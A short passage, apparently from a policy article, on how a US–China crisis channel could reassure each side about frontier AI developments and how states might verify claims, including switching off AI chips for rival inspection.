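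The channel would be most useful when the news was already public. After Anthropic told investors in November that it might soon meet its threshold, Chinese officials could read the filing as easily as American ones. A message through the channel could have added that people still directed the research and that the announcement was partly a precaution. The United States would lose little by sending such a message, which might prevent an overreaction.

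China would then have to decide whether to believe it, since the channel provides no means of checking. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, states could switch off their AI chips and let rival inspectors confirm that the chips had no power. That would be convincing, but it would shut down every service running on those chips. The two governments would have to work out less drastic checks through the dialogue, and they could begin with easier matters, such as which events each would report and who would answer the telephone. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
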